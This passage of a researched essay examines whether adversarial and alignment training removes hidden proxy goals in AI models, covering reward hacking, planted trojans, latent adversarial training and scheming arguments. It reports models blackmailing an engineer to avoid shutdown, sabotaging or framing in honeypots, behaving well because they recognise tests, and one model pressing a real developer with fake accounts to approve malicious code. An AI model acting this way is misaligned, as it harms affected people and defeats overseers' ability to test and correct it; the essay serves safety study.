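where $G$ is the policy's average regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. "Go to the corner" has a low $\lambda$ and wins at first. As $n$ grows, its regret counts for more, and eventually the more complex cheese-seeking policy wins. The proxy's average regret is proportional to the share of distinguishing levels, so making them ten times rarer delays the switch by at least a factor of ten. That would fit the dish agents that needed extra training at 0.1%, although real training only approximates the idealized learner.

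Later training may not remove an earlier goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 maze agents to reach one colored shape and then another. When later given a choice between two objects, the agents still tended to favor features of their first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as color, the agents also learned to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. But the second stage never showed these agents the old object beside the new one, so it didn't penalize the old preference.

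*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained language models on multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Many of the smaller models learned to pick A. On a test with shuffled answers, one with 1.5 billion parameters picked A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about what guessing would give. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still picked A.

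The researchers then trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers, so A was wrong in about three quarters of the problems. Some models returned almost to normal on math, but the habit of choosing A was more persistent outside math. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, two of the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A about 84% of the time, and two with a 3-billion-parameter model chose it 76% and 72% of the time.

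The 1.5-billion-parameter model also answered a question about careers in which option A was to earn money by killing people. It chose A in 84% of samples after the biased training and 70% after the corrective training, but never chose the same option when it was listed as B. This result comes from one question and one small model. The larger models in the same family mostly kept solving the problems during the biased training, so the corrective training had much less of a habit to remove.

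## Language models with hidden or covert misbehavior

A tester can find out whether a mouse has learned to head for the corner rather than the cheese by moving the cheese. A language model's misbehavior can be harder to detect. It may depend on a trigger that no tester thinks of, or the model may notice that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Developers can then train against every failure they find and still not know whether the misbehavior is gone or only rarer in the situations they tested.

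Researchers can study hidden misbehavior by planting it in a model, so that they know what triggers it. A 2024 experiment found that a planted behavior could survive adversarial training. Deliberate underperformance seems easier to remove. *All Publications*, a list kept by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, summarizes a December 2025 result in which further training reliably restored full performance in models that had been hiding their abilities. A trainer who knows the right answers can penalize underperformance directly, without looking for a trigger. But training also improved models that had hidden nothing, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

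The evidence on commercial models mostly concerns misbehavior that nobody planted.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior out of Claude. The paper's main measure is the average rate of misbehavior across three dilemmas, known as honeypots, that give the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

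The team first trained on cases that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehavior on the test fell only to 15%.

They then changed the answers by giving the model extra instructions while generating the transcripts, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The model in the new transcripts still declined to misbehave, but it more often discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on the new transcripts brought the rate down to about 3%.

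| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the 85-million-token set nearly eliminated misbehavior on the honeypots. But training on honeypot-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept separate from the training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider such training risky, because it can remove the misbehavior that developers were using to detect a wider problem while leaving most of that problem in place.

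Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from the training cases it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Similarly, the defended Go networks almost always beat the attackers they had trained on but often lost to new ones.

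### Training on advice and on reasons

The last row of the table comes from conversations in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude only gives advice, so the data look quite different from the honeypots, where the model acts as an agent with tools. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest honeypot set, with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in the separate audit.

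The quality of the answers mattered more than their subject. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. (The list of principles behind the company's jailbreak filters is a separate document.) When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

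Other training that never mentioned blackmail helped too. The team trained a model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories of AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use to ordinary chats containing harmful requests. Training on a mix that included these chats reduced honeypot misbehavior faster than training on the plain chats.

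These results fit the researchers' explanation of the original fault. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model was given an agent's task, it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model was not hiding a goal but had a gap in its training that broader training could fill. The success of the advice data is therefore weak evidence about a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons.

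The 1% figure also warrants caution because the researchers compared many variants of their datasets on the honeypots, which favors variants that happen to suit those three tests. The audit helps check for this, but it too covers a limited set of failures. Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose catastrophic action.

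They also found that a model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. They take this to mean that the model had not fully adopted the character described in its training.

### How far alignment training carries over

Models that behave well in training cases can act on quite different values elsewhere, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they had models read synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and learn different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. By choosing the documents well, Li and colleagues substantially reduced misbehavior such as blackmail. But the effect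 also means that a developer cannot infer a model's values from the examples it was trained to imitate.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues report the best of many attempts, and their own failures, including the honeypot set and the advice data without its final rewrite, are examples of the poor generalization Lindsey describes. Broad generalization is possible, but developers cannot assume it and need tests unlike the training data to check for it.

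Improving a model's score on a chosen test, by contrast, is becoming routine. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked autonomously to train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten that raised the scores without making the models less capable. These fixes are useful if the benchmarks capture the underlying fault. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders have trouble judging this, because companies publish alignment scores but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

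### Recognizing the test

A model can also score low on misalignment because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing evaluations and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers checked this by altering the model's internal representations, called activations. They identified a direction in the activations associated with being in a test and subtracted it while the model worked. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The true rate outside tests could be higher, since the suppression was incomplete, or lower, since altering activations may disturb the model's behavior in other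 ways. Either way, the zero did not measure how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios. Thousands of artificial dilemmas with an obvious temptation could well teach a model to recognize honeypots as well as respond to them correctly. Neither source shows that this training caused the model's awareness of being tested, and a more capable model might recognize tests without it. But if the training did have this effect, the shortcut would resemble the one that Ziegler suspected in the injury classifier, which may have learned to recognize how attacks were written.

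Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, encountered the same difficulty in 2025 when it worked with OpenAI to train reasoning models against covert actions. These actions became much less common in the tests but did not disappear. The trained models also identified more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5 percent. If further training leaves its conduct unchanged but raises recognition to 96 percent, they will measure 0.4 percent. The apparent improvement is more than twelvefold, and in use the model is exactly as dangerous as before. In general, the measured rate is

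$$m = (1-q)\,r$$

where $r$ is the rate of misbehavior in situations the model takes to be real and $q$ is the share of tests it recognizes. A fall in $m$ is evidence of a fall in $r$ only if the testers know what happened to $q$.

A model can also mistake the real world for part of a test, and the consequences are then visible. In 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

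By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to every production model since Opus 4.5, but serious misbehavior continued to turn up in later models. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being in a test. A lower published rate of misbehavior will not settle the question for outsiders if two organizations with close access to the models cannot agree.

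### Attacking the model's internal state

Subtracting the test-awareness direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations made the model show behavior that its testers had not been able to provoke with text. In latent adversarial training, the attacker similarly alters the model's activations directly, but during training, so nobody has to find an input that triggers the failure.

Latent adversarial training is a practical method related to the relaxed adversarial training that Hubinger set out in 2019, in which an adversary may describe a dangerous situation without producing it. The name "latent adversarial training" appeared the same year in work on image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained against altered pictures were still vulnerable to changes in their inner layers, and trained them against those changes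 as well. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used the method against failures that the developers had not identified.

To see how it works, divide the model into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the second, $g$, turns the activations into an output. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ between them, and training minimizes the loss that results:

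$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the objective used for image classifiers, except that the attacker changes activations instead of pixels. Activations are continuous, so the attacker can follow a gradient even when the input is text.

A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 has to check for them, and some of its activations must then encode the result. An attacker who pushes those activations toward the values for "factors present" could trigger the misbehavior without knowing the factors, and training could then penalize it. In principle, the same method would work on a model that misbehaves only when it classifies an input as not being a test.

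Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans, which are planted behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger, without using the triggers in training. The method also helped models resist classes of attack that were absent from training. The trojan result is better evidence than a low score on a honeypot, because a researcher who plants a trojan knows the trigger and can check whether it still works, which is impossible for a behavior that arose by accident.

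Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific aim. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmless answer $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$-\log P(r \mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c \mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The attacker's change therefore makes the harmful answer likely and the harmless one unlikely. The model then trains on the same expression with $c$ and $r$ swapped and the attacker's change still in place. A separate term, calculated without any attack, keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they should be.

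The search takes little computation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which implements a version of this method, gives the attacker 16 gradient steps to find each change and trains the model for 500 steps. GCG, which searches over text, is far slower.

Targeted adversarial training requires a harmful answer to aim for. Developers don't need to know what triggers the misbehavior, but they do need to know what it would look like. With an unknown proxy goal they may not, because an agent pursuing it might do something that looks harmless in isolation. Untargeted adversarial training requires only correct answers, but its attacks can use any change that raises the loss, so they may produce ordinary mistakes and never trigger the hidden behavior.

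Setting the limit $\epsilon$ is also difficult. If it is too small, the attacker may be unable to move the activations as far as the real trigger would. If it is too large, the attacker can create internal states that no text would produce, and the model may learn to handle those without changing its response to the real trigger. Perturbing the model at several layers, as the 2026 implementation does, gives the attacker more places to find the relevant state but doesn't guarantee that it will. The attacker no longer has to find the right input, as it would in a search over text, but it still has to reach the right internal state.

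### METR's review of the risk from current models

Developers must still decide whether to use a model when they cannot rule out hidden failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behavior from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. For context-dependent misalignment, which is closer to a rare failure or a hidden proxy goal, it claims that the expected harm is low. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. Its stated limitations include that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

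METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, reviewed this argument in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

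Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. On that view, limited capabilities are a stronger reason for reassurance than the falling rates of misbehavior in Anthropic's tests, but that reason will weaken as models become more capable.

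Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

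## What residual failure rates imply for hidden proxy goals

Once somebody finds a jailbreak, developers can add it to the count of failures that training missed. Nobody can keep such a count for hidden proxy goals in commercial models, because nobody knows which goals to look for. To judge how well adversarial training would remove them, people reason from its record on other failures. The pessimistic version of that reasoning runs as follows:

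1. Researchers who pushed adversarial training hard still left failures that a new attacker could find.
2. Training corrects a proxy goal only in situations where the model acts on the goal and loses reward by doing so.
3. Developers have to find those situations by much the same kind of search that finds other failures.
4. Some proxy goals will therefore survive training.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not strictly follow. An attacker who finds one new failure shows that the defenders missed something, but a proxy goal escapes detection only if the developers miss every situation that would expose it. Suppose five kinds of situation would expose a proxy goal, and a search has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each kind. The search will miss all five only about 0.03 percent of the time. If the five were unrelated failures, the same search would miss at least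 one of them about 67 percent of the time.

The pessimistic conclusion could still be true if the search misses all five kinds for the same reason, such as a tester never thinking of gold objects other than coins. It could also be true if training on the situations the search finds doesn't change the model's behavior in the others. The Go programs are the best evidence for the second possibility.

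### One flaw in many positions

KataGo's trouble with rings resembles a proxy goal, because a single flaw that is harmless in nearly every ordinary game causes it to lose from a huge number of positions. After training on rings, KataGo could handle the ones it had seen but kept losing to new ones. This suggests that training on some instances of a flaw does not reliably correct the flaw itself.

Tseng and colleagues found that what the program learned from one variation of the ring did not carry over smoothly to the next, even though the rings from the nine rounds of attack and defense look only subtly different to people. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks against the defended programs without a computer. Training might likewise teach a gold-seeking agent to give up cupcakes, and later gold watches, without ever teaching it that only coins count.

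Go is an easy case for training in one respect, because the program normally loses the game when its ring of stones is captured. An assistant with a proxy goal may still produce work that its judges approve of, so training may not penalize the goal.

In another respect, a proxy goal may be easier to correct than the ring flaw. KataGo had no reliable method for judging rings, so training had to build one. A language model with a proxy goal may already represent the intended goal accurately, in which case training only has to redirect the model toward it. Some of the maze mice, for example, learned to seek cheese anywhere after training with cheese only near the corner. The Go results make it plausible that a proxy goal could survive many partial corrections, but they don't show how often this would happen.

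### Mistakes that a capable model could avoid

Many of the recorded failures came from a lack of understanding, but dmz expected that a system skilled enough to cause a catastrophe could also avoid causing one, given the right incentives. Kay Kozaronek asked in the comments what the right incentives were, and nobody replied. A more capable system can learn to avoid catastrophes more easily, but its developers still have to find the situations to train it on.

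Jailbreaks suggest that ability alone does not solve the problem. A model that explains how to make a weapon understands a good deal about weapons, and it usually refuses when a user asks plainly, so it could have refused the disguised request too. Some of these failures may still be misunderstandings, since a disguise can hide what the user is asking for, but they are closer to the dangerous case than failing to notice a bruise in a story.

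The records also mix serious failures with trivial ones. The nonprofit FAR.AI gives a toy example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). A self-driving car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing, but a flaw in its reward gives it 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Anyone with the stickers can make the car waste its passengers' time but can't make it crash. A developer could tolerate a high rate of such failures and concentrate on ruling out crashes. This requires knowing which behaviors are catastrophic, and that is harder to know for an assistant that handles thousands of kinds of task than for a car.

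### Situations the model will actually meet

To find a jailbreak, someone has to want the forbidden answer and keep trying, and the successful prompt may be one that no ordinary user would type. A proxy goal that showed only on such prompts would do little harm. Carlsmith therefore sets a lower bar than perfect robustness. An AI system meets it by not seeking power in harmful ways on any input it will actually receive, given the options it will actually have. Even a system with a bad goal can meet this standard if its developers never give it the opportunity to act on the goal.

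By that standard, attack success rates overstate the danger of a proxy goal when the attacks rely on inputs that would never come up in use. But they can also understate it, because a proxy goal needs no attacker. The model acts on it whenever a distinguishing situation arises, even if everyone involved means well. The expected number of such failures in $N$ uses is

$$N \cdot d \cdot a$$

where $d$ is the share of uses that are distinguishing situations and $a$ is the chance that the model then follows the proxy. If $d$ is one in ten million and $a$ is 1, a billion uses will produce about 100 failures. A jailbreak contest measures neither number.

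The share $d$ can also rise after testing. Companies give models new tools and new kinds of work, and an agent that chooses its own route can bring about distinguishing situations, as when a gold-seeker walks toward the pastry shop. Carlsmith describes scenarios in which a model never plans against its developers during training but later tries to take control, because its situation is very different from those in training, it has new options, or it has reconsidered its goals. He worries less about such models than about schemers, because they don't try to manipulate their tests during training.

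### Why a plain proxy-seeker fails its tests

Carlsmith's case for optimism begins with models that do not game their training. He imagines an AI system trained to help scientists that learns to follow its curiosity, even when this requires dishonesty or causes harm. Suppose it cares only about the current episode, meaning the period over which training rewards the consequences of its actions. If testers give it a chance to satisfy its curiosity by lying, it will lie, even if it knows that a penalty will follow and that training will change its goals, because it gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode. So a model that understands its training will hide its goals only if hiding them serves some aim it has.

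Goals that extend beyond the episode can reduce a model's reward in training. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter may make an eventual solution more likely, but it earns no reward. Developers can also deliberately create situations where such goals reduce reward. An agent that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time should be willing to give up coins now for more coins after the episode ends. Developers can offer it that trade and penalize it for accepting.

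He calls this mundane adversarial training because it uses only situations that developers can set up. The search is in one way easier than a search for jailbreaks, because jailbreakers work against a model's training to refuse. A plain proxy-seeker does nothing to avoid discovery, so the tester only has to think of the right offer.

### Slack, thoroughness and timing

A penalty may still be too small to remove the goal if training leaves enough slack, meaning that it tolerates scores far enough below the best possible one. Carlsmith compares low-slack training to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and high-slack training to a firm where employees drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some profit sometimes. With high slack, a proxy goal that slightly reduces reward can survive even if training includes situations that expose it, as the regret theorems show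 for game agents.

Stronger training pressure does not help remove a hidden proxy goal if training never includes situations where pursuing the proxy lowers reward. Developers need both strong pressure and varied training situations.

Carlsmith leans toward less slack because it leaves less uncertainty about which goals a model could have ended up with. He thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data. But his analogy also suggests a danger, since he notes that employees who survive at the ruthless firm might focus on the profits their supervisors *think* they are making.

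He is less confident about thoroughness. Developers may be unable to think of every proxy goal that earns enough reward to survive, especially if they cannot inspect the model's internal reasoning. The failure records are most relevant to this part of his argument. Attackers in several of the experiments kept reusing a few methods that worked, and people looking for proxy goals may well do the same.

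Adversarial training is also hard to time, because it is most dependable before a model has the situational awareness it needs to game its training. Developers may not know when a model gains that awareness or be able to delay it. A language model trained on much of the internet may be close to it before developers begin to shape its goals, and new goals can form afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already recognized many of its evaluations as tests, which suggests that the dependable period is short for current models, if it exists.

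Weighing these and many other considerations, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent, which he described as a gut estimate. The figure applies to a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat better than human level, trained with the ordinary methods of 2023 on varied long-term tasks.

### What a penalty can produce after situational awareness

Suppose an agent understands its training but still takes a cupcake, and the developers penalize it. Several changes to its goals would restore the lost reward. The table shows how the agent would behave after each change when offered a coin alongside another gold object.

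| What the agent now pursues | Cupcake, in a test | Gold watch, in a test | Gold watch, when it is sure nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Anything gold except cupcakes | Takes the coin | Takes the watch | Takes the watch |
| Reward for its own sake | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Unclear, with no reward at stake |
| Power later, in order to get more gold | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | May take the watch |

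All four agents pass the original test. A new test with a watch exposes the agent that only learned to avoid cupcakes, but not the two that game their training.

Carlsmith asks which of these changes training would reach most easily, given that it adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that each have to improve the reward. One argument for expecting gaming is that so many long-term goals would give a model a reason to score well that one of them is probably close to its current goal. For example, "get gold coins in this episode" becomes such a goal if the time limit disappears. Carlsmith also outlines a related argument by Hubinger that beginning to game training corrects all of a model's mismatches with the reward at once, whereas moving toward the intended goal corrects each remaining mismatch only after a new situation exposes it.

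There are also reasons to expect training to produce the intended goal. Training has pushed the model toward that goal from the start, so the model may already be close to it, just as an agent that collects round gold things is close to one that collects gold coins. Training may also be unable to move a model gradually toward scheming. If a model cares slightly more about the future but still has no prospect of escaping its developers' control in that time, the change earns no extra reward, so training would not favor it. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, but he does not think it rules scheming out.

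The failure records cannot establish how often a model responds to a penalty by gaming it. The image classifiers, the injury filter and the Go programs had no concept of being in training, so they could not have done this. Language models could, but their failure rate in tests should fall whether or not they gamed the penalty, which is why the result of OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions is hard to interpret.

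A different kind of test can identify some of the agents in the table. Carlsmith suggests giving a model credible evidence that bad behavior will earn reward in the current episode. A model that values reward for its own sake should then misbehave openly. A schemer might decline because it expects to gain more later if it appears trustworthy, and testers would not know what to offer it instead. Developers who simply penalize whatever such a test reveals may teach the model to be more cautious about when it shows its goals.

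### When the judge can be fooled

A penalty works only if the judge recognizes the behavior as wrong. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI mainly argues that the judge may fail to. Many alignment methods use one AI system, the helper, to train or check another, the main system. Most commonly, the helper is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate an answer. The main system then trains to get high scores from it.

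FAR.AI expects helpers to be as vulnerable to attack as other machine-learning systems, and expects the main system to exploit them. The main system can do this without bad intentions. Some reward models give high scores to gibberish, and a system trained against such a model for long enough will drift toward gibberish.

FAR.AI rated the risk high for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. It rated the risk low to medium for imitation, where the main system only has to match examples, and for tools that audit a finished system. But if a company adjusts its training after each failed audit and tries again, the main system gets repeated chances to find a weakness in the audit.

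If a helper model used in training is itself vulnerable, exposing a proxy goal may not correct it. For example, if the reward model scores a gold cupcake as a coin, training strengthens the proxy goal when it should weaken it.

Adversarial training can produce a system that seems robust when the helper system attacks it but isn't. In a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues, cited by FAR.AI, networks trained on small perturbations resisted the usual attacks but remained vulnerable to adversarial images made using another network. Training with the stronger attack of Mądry and colleagues largely avoided this problem.

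In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. Its definition of "solved" required only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

A commenter on FAR.AI's post replied that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the main system is currently giving, not about every possible input. If training begins to exploit a weakness, the bad answers will appear among the samples that people rate, and the new ratings will correct the reward model. On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive because it takes more ratings, but the commenter expected larger models to need fewer. Someone defending the post accepted part of this, but warned that the number of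 ratings could grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits individually. They also doubted that correcting exploits as a side effect of rating would work better than deliberate adversarial training had.

The commenter's objection is convincing for exploits that people can see, but it depends on the main system being unable to fool the raters. It also does not cover a proxy goal that has yet to affect any answer, because frequent ratings keep the reward model accurate about current behavior, and a hidden proxy is dangerous in situations that have not come up.

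FAR.AI also suggested periodically resetting the main system to an earlier saved version and retraining it with the improved helper. The final system would then never have earned reward from an exploit that the helper had since learned to catch. This could save developers from having to remove a habit the model has already learned, but somebody still has to notice the exploit.

### One failure rate, two causes

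A failure rate is also not enough to tell whether the failures share a cause. Two hypothetical assistants could each fail on one task in 10,000 for different reasons. The first has the same small chance of failing on every task. The second has a proxy goal and fails only when the proxy and the intended goal favor different actions. This happens on one task in 10,000, and the assistant follows the proxy every time. In a test of 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, each assistant has a 37 percent chance of making no errors.

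| | Scattered errors | One coherent proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million ordinary tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a failed task fails again | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Failures per million, majority vote of three attempts | 0.03 | 100 |
| Failures per million if distinguishing situations become 1,000 times as common | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chance that most of 1,000 copies fail on the same random task | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

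The majority vote nearly eliminates scattered errors, because two of three independent attempts have to fail, which has a probability of about $3p^2$ when $p$ is small. It doesn't reduce failures caused by the proxy, because all three attempts fail for the same reason. If 1,000 copies of either assistant are given the same random task, an average of 0.1 copies fail. That average comes almost entirely from single failures when errors are scattered, whereas with the proxy it comes from a rare event in which all 1,000 copies fail at once.

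Harm from a proxy goal also adds up faster than harm from scattered errors. Suppose each failure misdirects one dollar. If 10,000 scattered errors are equally likely to help or hurt a given account, they will typically change its balance by about 100 dollars. A proxy goal that favors the account in all 10,000 failures will raise the balance by 10,000 dollars.

A coherent proxy goal is nevertheless a better target for adversarial training than scattered errors. Scattered errors are equally likely on every task, so an attacker can't narrow the search. Once an attacker finds a situation where pursuing the proxy leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal, developers can reproduce the failure, study it and train on it.

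Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between these two kinds of error in real models. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias comes from what the model does on average, and variance comes from differences between attempts. If a model fails a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, its squared error is $p$, the sum of $p^2$ of squared bias and $p(1-p)$ of variance. Variance makes up 99.99 percent of the squared error for the assistant with scattered errors and none of it for the assistant with the proxy.

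Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more random errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

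That is some evidence against the idea that most failures come from a coherent proxy, at least in models of that generation, but much weaker evidence against a proxy that rarely causes failures. If a model gets 10 percent of tasks wrong and a proxy causes one failure in 10,000 tasks, the proxy accounts for only 0.1 percent of the failures. A test set would contain none of those failures if it lacked situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear correct answers, for which they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

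Rerunning a failed task is an easy way to tell a random error from a consistent one. But a consistent failure can still come from misjudgment, as KataGo's losses to ring-shaped groups of stones do. To find out whether a goal is causing the failure, testers have to change the situation, for instance by blocking the route the model took, and see whether it reaches the same result another way.
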